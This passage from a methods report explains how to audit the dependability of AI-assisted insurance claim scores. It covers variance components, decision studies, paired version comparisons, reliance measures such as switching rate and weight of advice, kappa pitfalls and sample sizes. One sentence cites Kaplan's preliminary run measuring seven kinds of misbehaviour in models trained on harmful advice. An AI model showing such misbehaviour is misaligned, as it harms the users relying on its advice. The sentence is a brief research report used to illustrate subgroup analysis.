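Such a design uses a statistical method called generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book and researchers have long used for tests marked by human raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to language models. The researcher decides what the scores should distinguish (here, claim files) and which conditions are interchangeable, such as assessors, acceptable wordings and runs. A generalizability study then estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study uses those estimates to predict how dependable the scores would be under other arrangements, such as two assessors per file.

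Suppose the insurer's audit finds these variance components for AI-assisted scores:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | Some claims are more severe than others |
| People | 30 | Some assessors score higher on every file (level noise) |
| People by case | 60 | Assessors respond differently to particular files (pattern noise, plus occasion noise unless people repeat files) |
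| Prompts | 5 | Some wordings lead to higher scores on every file |
| Prompts by case | 10 | A wording raises scores on some files and lowers them on others |
| Runs | 15 | The same prompt brings back different answers |

Only the first row is wanted. The dependability index is its share of the total:

dependability = σ²case / (σ²case + σ²error)

For one decision by one assessor with one AI answer, the error variance is 30 + 60 + 5 + 10 + 15 = 120, and the index is 200/320, or 0.63. Averaging over several people, prompts or runs divides the matching components by that number:

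| Arrangement | Error variance | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor, one AI answer | 120 | 0.63 |
| One assessor, average of five runs | 108 | 0.65 |
| Two assessors who share one AI answer | 75 | 0.73 |
| Two assessors with separate prompts and runs | 60 | 0.77 |

Averaging five runs reduces only the run-to-run part of the error, from 15 to 3. Adding a second assessor halves the 90 that comes from people. But if both assessors share one AI answer, its 30 points of error remain in full, and even a very large panel sharing that answer could not get above 200/230, or 0.87.

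If two assessors each see a separate AI answer, the average of their scores is more dependable, but their scores are closer to each other if they see the same answer. An insurer that assigns one assessor to each claim has no scores to average, so it would gain more from the shared answer.

If one person ranks all the files with a single wording, a tendency to score everything high doesn't change the order. The insurer can then leave out the 30 for people and the 5 for prompts, which gives a generalizability coefficient of 200/285, or 0.70. This coefficient would be the wrong choice for settlements, because the level of the score decides how much a claimant receives.

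Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated scores from three models, shows that repeat runs alone can be misleading. Five runs of any single prompt and model agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the dependability of one score was 0.67 when other prompts and models were treated as equally acceptable. Repeating the call five times raised it to 0.71, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.84.

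Tests of an AI model alone can also show more run-to-run variability than an audit of final decisions would. In the reliance-weight model, if everyone moves halfway to the AI's answer, a run-to-run variance of 60 in the answers becomes 15 in the decisions, so a model-only test would overstate the variance in decisions fourfold.

A study has to repeat each source of variability it is meant to separate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 automated essay scores, one for each combination of writer, task, text encoder and scoring method. With only one score per combination, the researchers could not separate random error from the interaction among all four factors. Brittlebench had a similar limit, which is why the insurer runs each prompt twice.

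Researchers estimate the components with a mixed model, a type of regression that handles several overlapping sources of variation and works even when some scores are missing. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply the same family of models to AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

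### Reporting a version change as a difference

The insurer wants to know what this replacement will do to its claims, not how much model versions vary in general. Adding a row for model versions to the table of variances would not show this. A variance has no direction, so it can't show whether the new version is stricter. With only two versions, the estimate would also be almost worthless, because a 95% interval for a variance based on two values runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it.

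A paired difference answers that directly. It is the new version's score minus the old version's on each file, averaged across files. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats models as fixed and questions as a random sample. This approach gives the same result as the paired comparison for two models, and it extends to any number of models.

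Pairing also makes small changes easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for a 164-question coding test on which a model gets about half the answers right. If researchers compare only two models' overall scores, the difference must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically reliable. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating such thresholds in advance. It also advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance, which is sensible for an audit too, since staff will see answers produced at the ordinary setting.

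The study should report how many files moved in each direction alongside the average difference, because opposite changes can cancel out. It should also report differences by type of case. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of misbehaviour after training models on harmful advice. The overall score did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly. An insurer that checked only the overall average could miss that one model version is harsher on fire claims and more lenient on burst-pipe claims than another.

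Kaplan's tests also used six paraphrases of each question, and the analysis counts each question, not each paraphrase, as the independent unit. Similarly, four AI answers on each of 60 files count as 60 independent observations of a version change, not 240, because if the new version handles a file badly, all four answers will probably be affected.

### Studies that split real model output

Several studies have divided the variation in real model output by source, with very different results. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten prompts asking for creative uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times per model. They counted the ideas and used an automated system to score their originality.

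In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies the transcripts of 1,946 calls in which executives answered analysts' questions. Each model scored every transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, using identical instructions and a temperature of 0.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges decide whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, and separately tested three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

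| Task | Cases | Prompt | Model | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | One task only | 36% | 41% | 12% model by prompt, 11% runs |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | One task only | 4% | 51% | 11% model by prompt, 34% runs |
| Company calls, average of 13 measures (Boustanifar and Mansouri) | 34% | Not varied | 33% | 32% model by case, including chance |
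| Safety of replies (Messing) | 21% | Under 0.5% | 44% | 17% judge by case, 12% judge by prompt, rest small |
| Exam questions (Messing) | 80% | 3%, with interactions | 7% | 10% model by case |

Readers are most likely to misinterpret the 36% for prompts. Four of the ten prompts in the creative study were minor variations of the basic one (a paraphrase, a formatting rule, a new order and added typos), and these had no significant effect on originality. The large effects came from prompts that told the model to avoid generic ideas, to think across different fields or to be "the most creative person on the planet". Most of the 36% therefore reflects differences in what the prompts asked for, rather than sensitivity to irrelevant wording. It still shows how much colleagues' results could differ if one of them had learned a clever prompt.

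In the company calls, differences between transcripts accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores, but 13% for integrity and 4% for a measure of how specific the answers were. The last result is surprising because the instructions explicitly told the models to count names, dates, amounts and similar items, then divide by the number of words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice as many. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. An office that wants consistent scores should therefore use ordinary software for the arithmetic.

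Some disagreements were about what the question meant. In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model rated the political risk at 0.75 because of this discussion, while Alibaba's model also mentioned it but gave 0. A definition of political risk that covers tariffs would probably settle this case, but extra runs would not.

Averaging the seven models' scores improved the consistency of transcript rankings more than that of the absolute scores. Ten of the 13 averaged measures had a ranking reliability of at least 0.80, but only five reached 0.80 for dependability, which measures the consistency of the absolute scores.

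### Why the shares do not transfer

Each source's share of the total variance depends on how much the other sources contribute. If the insurer had audited only borderline files, the variance between cases might have been 50 instead of 200. Dependability would then fall from 0.63 to 50/170, or 0.29, even though assessors, prompts and runs varied as much as before. The plastic-bottle study had only one task, so all the variance came from prompts, models and runs, and their shares look large for that reason alone.

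The choice of prompts and models matters just as much. Messing excluded a fifth exam prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share from 3% to 70%, so one faulty prompt could change whether a study finds wording unimportant or dominant.

Studies also divide different totals. Messing's shares describe the variance of an average over many cases, while those of Haase and colleagues and of Boustanifar and Mansouri describe single scores. The insurer's components show how much this changes. Suppose one assessor scores 100 files with one wording and reports the average. The 200 for cases shrinks to 2 and the 15 for runs to 0.15, but the 30 for the assessor and the 5 for the wording stay whole:

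| Source | Share of the variance of one score | Share of the variance of a 100-file average |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 63% | 5% |
| People | 9% | 79% |
| Prompts | 2% | 13% |
| Runs | 5% | 0.4% |

The interactions make up the rest. Messing notes that run-to-run variation was large for individual items in the safety test, so a share of under 0.5% for runs in a benchmark average does not mean that a claimant can ignore them.

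Variances in the original units are easier to apply elsewhere than percentages. Another insurer can use the finding that two runs typically differ by 5 points, provided it uses the same scale on similar claims. Even then, a pilot on its own files is safer, and Messing recommends one for the same reason.

### Measuring reliance

The audit's log makes it possible to measure reliance in several ways, and they can give different impressions of the same person. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of those that apply to choices between fixed answers:

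| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all final decisions that match the AI |
| Switching rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer |
| Relative AI reliance | The switching rate when the AI is right and the person was wrong |
| Relative self-reliance | How often the person keeps their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong |

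For numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the reliance weight calculated from one decision.

Agreement is the weakest measure of reliance because it counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switching rate excludes those cases but doesn't measure whether the person was right to switch. Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with the AI on 20 of 100 yes-or-no files, and the AI is right on 12 of those 20. Each switches to the AI's answer on 12 files, so both have an agreement rate of 92% and a switching rate of 60%. Ana switches on 10 of the 12 files where the AI is right and 2 of the 8 where it is wrong, while Ben switches on 7 of the 12 and 5 of the 8. Relative AI reliance, the share of the AI's correct answers that they switch to, is 83% for Ana and 58% for Ben. Relative self-reliance, the share of their own correct answers that they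 keep, is 75% for Ana and 38% for Ben. Ana ends up right on 16 of the disputed files and Ben on 10, about what he would get by switching at random 60% of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of losing accuracy: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the files contained enough information to tell when the AI was right, the ideal assessor would also switch in 12 of the 20, so neither Ana nor Ben would have any reliance loss. Ben's loss would be entirely discrimination loss, and telling him to trust the AI less would not fix it.

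Following the AI on the wrong cases can also make people seem to rely on it both too little and too much. The framework measures people's decisions against the best ones they could have made with the information they had. This is fairer than expecting them to know which answers would turn out to be wrong, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate the best decision.

The weight of advice can be misleading when the AI nearly agrees with the person. If an assessor starts at 40, sees the AI's answer of 41 and settles on 43 after rereading the file, the weight is 3, because the assessor moved three points and the AI's answer was only one point away. Researchers can exclude cases with very small gaps or estimate the weight from many cases together, but they should report which they did, because the choice affects both the average weight and how much it varies between people.

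Most of these measures require an initial answer, but *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that people who turn to the AI first may never form one. The insurer's random assignment avoids this problem. If two AI answers to a file are 10 points apart, and the assessors who saw the higher one finish 4 points higher on average, they gave the AI's answer an average weight of 0.4. This method can't measure the weight in any single decision, but it works for people who open the chatbot before the file. The pension experiment in South Korea measured influence in much the same way.

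Most of the published evidence comes from other conditions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants made an initial decision before seeing the advice, and 20 used novices. They also warn against replacing measures of appropriate reliance with trust questionnaires, because someone can trust a system and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

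### Kappa and the rate of yes decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, many audits report kappa, and its formula can be rearranged as

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The disagreement expected by chance depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two assessors disagree on 10% of claims. If each approves half of the claims, chance would produce 50% disagreement, and kappa is 0.80. If each approves 90%, chance would produce only 18%, and kappa is 0.44. An AI that made assessors more lenient could therefore lower kappa even if they disagreed no more often than before.

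In the English mammograms, for example, Quinn and colleagues found that disagreement between readers fell from 6.4% at first screenings to 2.8% at later ones, when earlier images were available for comparison. Kappa stayed at 0.62 because recalls were also rarer, which reduced the disagreement expected by chance from 16.7% to 7.2%. They therefore advise against using kappa for comparisons in which the recall rate varies.

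That criticism of kappa is a little unfair. Of the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both wanted to recall 48% at first screenings and 46% at later ones. Agreement about recalls had not improved, and there were fewer recalls. PABAK, one of the reported alternatives, is twice the agreement rate minus one. It rises from 0.87 at first screenings to 0.94 at later ones, but readers who recalled women at random at the first-screening rates would still score 0.67. No single figure serves every purpose, so an audit should publish all four counts: both yes, both no and each kind of disagreement.

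### Accuracy beside agreement

No measure of consistency can detect a mistake that everyone shares. In Kishore's simulation, the averaged AI scores agreed with human raters at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. But the AI scores were also inflated for longer texts, a bias Kishore had built into the simulation. The bias appeared only when the gap between AI and human scores was compared with the length of each text.

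*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) examined sixteen models' ratings of transcripts from real primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to those of trained observers, and they were often negatively related to how much the teachers' pupils learned. Combining the models' ratings, even by counting only unanimous votes, made them match learning less well. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so standardising both would have removed little of it. Pupils' progress is a demanding standard, since it depends on much that a transcript does not contain, but these results are a good reason to check AI advice against outcomes when they exist.

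Even without accepted right answers, an audit can show whether assisted decisions are higher or lower on average than unaided ones. This would reveal a shift caused by the AI, but not which average is better.

### How many cases, people and prompts

Each variance component is limited by the number of units behind it, and more of one kind cannot make up for too few of another. The following ranges are 95% intervals for an estimated variance of 30 between people, on the optimistic assumption that the audit measures each person's average perfectly:

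| Number of people | Plausible range for the variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1,185 |
| 5 | 11 to 248 |
| 10 | 14 to 100 |
| 30 | 19 to 54 |

The same arithmetic applies to prompts, which are easier to add than people. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings. If only three models are available, it is better to treat them as fixed effects and make no claim about other models.

Adding cases while using only one prompt and one AI judge can make the reported uncertainty more misleading. Messing tested this with 4,676 contests between chatbots. With 100 contests, the usual 95% interval from a single prompt and judge had reasonable coverage of the average over all prompts and judges. With 2,000, it contained that average only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from one arbitrary choice of prompt and judge.

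Estimating a flip rate precisely takes more cases than people tend to expect. If the result changes between versions for 4 of the 60 files, the true flip rate could be from about 3% to 16%.

Measures of overreliance need the most files because they use only the cases in which the AI is wrong and the person was initially right. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of files and assessors would have been right on half of those. Each assessor's 20 assisted files then contain one such case on average. Because only half of the files have initial scores, the whole team supplies about 12 usable cases. The insurer could use these to estimate a rough rate for the office, but not to identify which assessors rely on the AI too much. Planting extra errors would supply more cases, but it might teach people to distrust the tool during the audit.

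A pilot can show where to concentrate effort before the insurer takes 24 people away from their work. In one of Messing's tests of AI ratings, a small pilot led to the same broad conclusions about what to add as a full run eight times its size.
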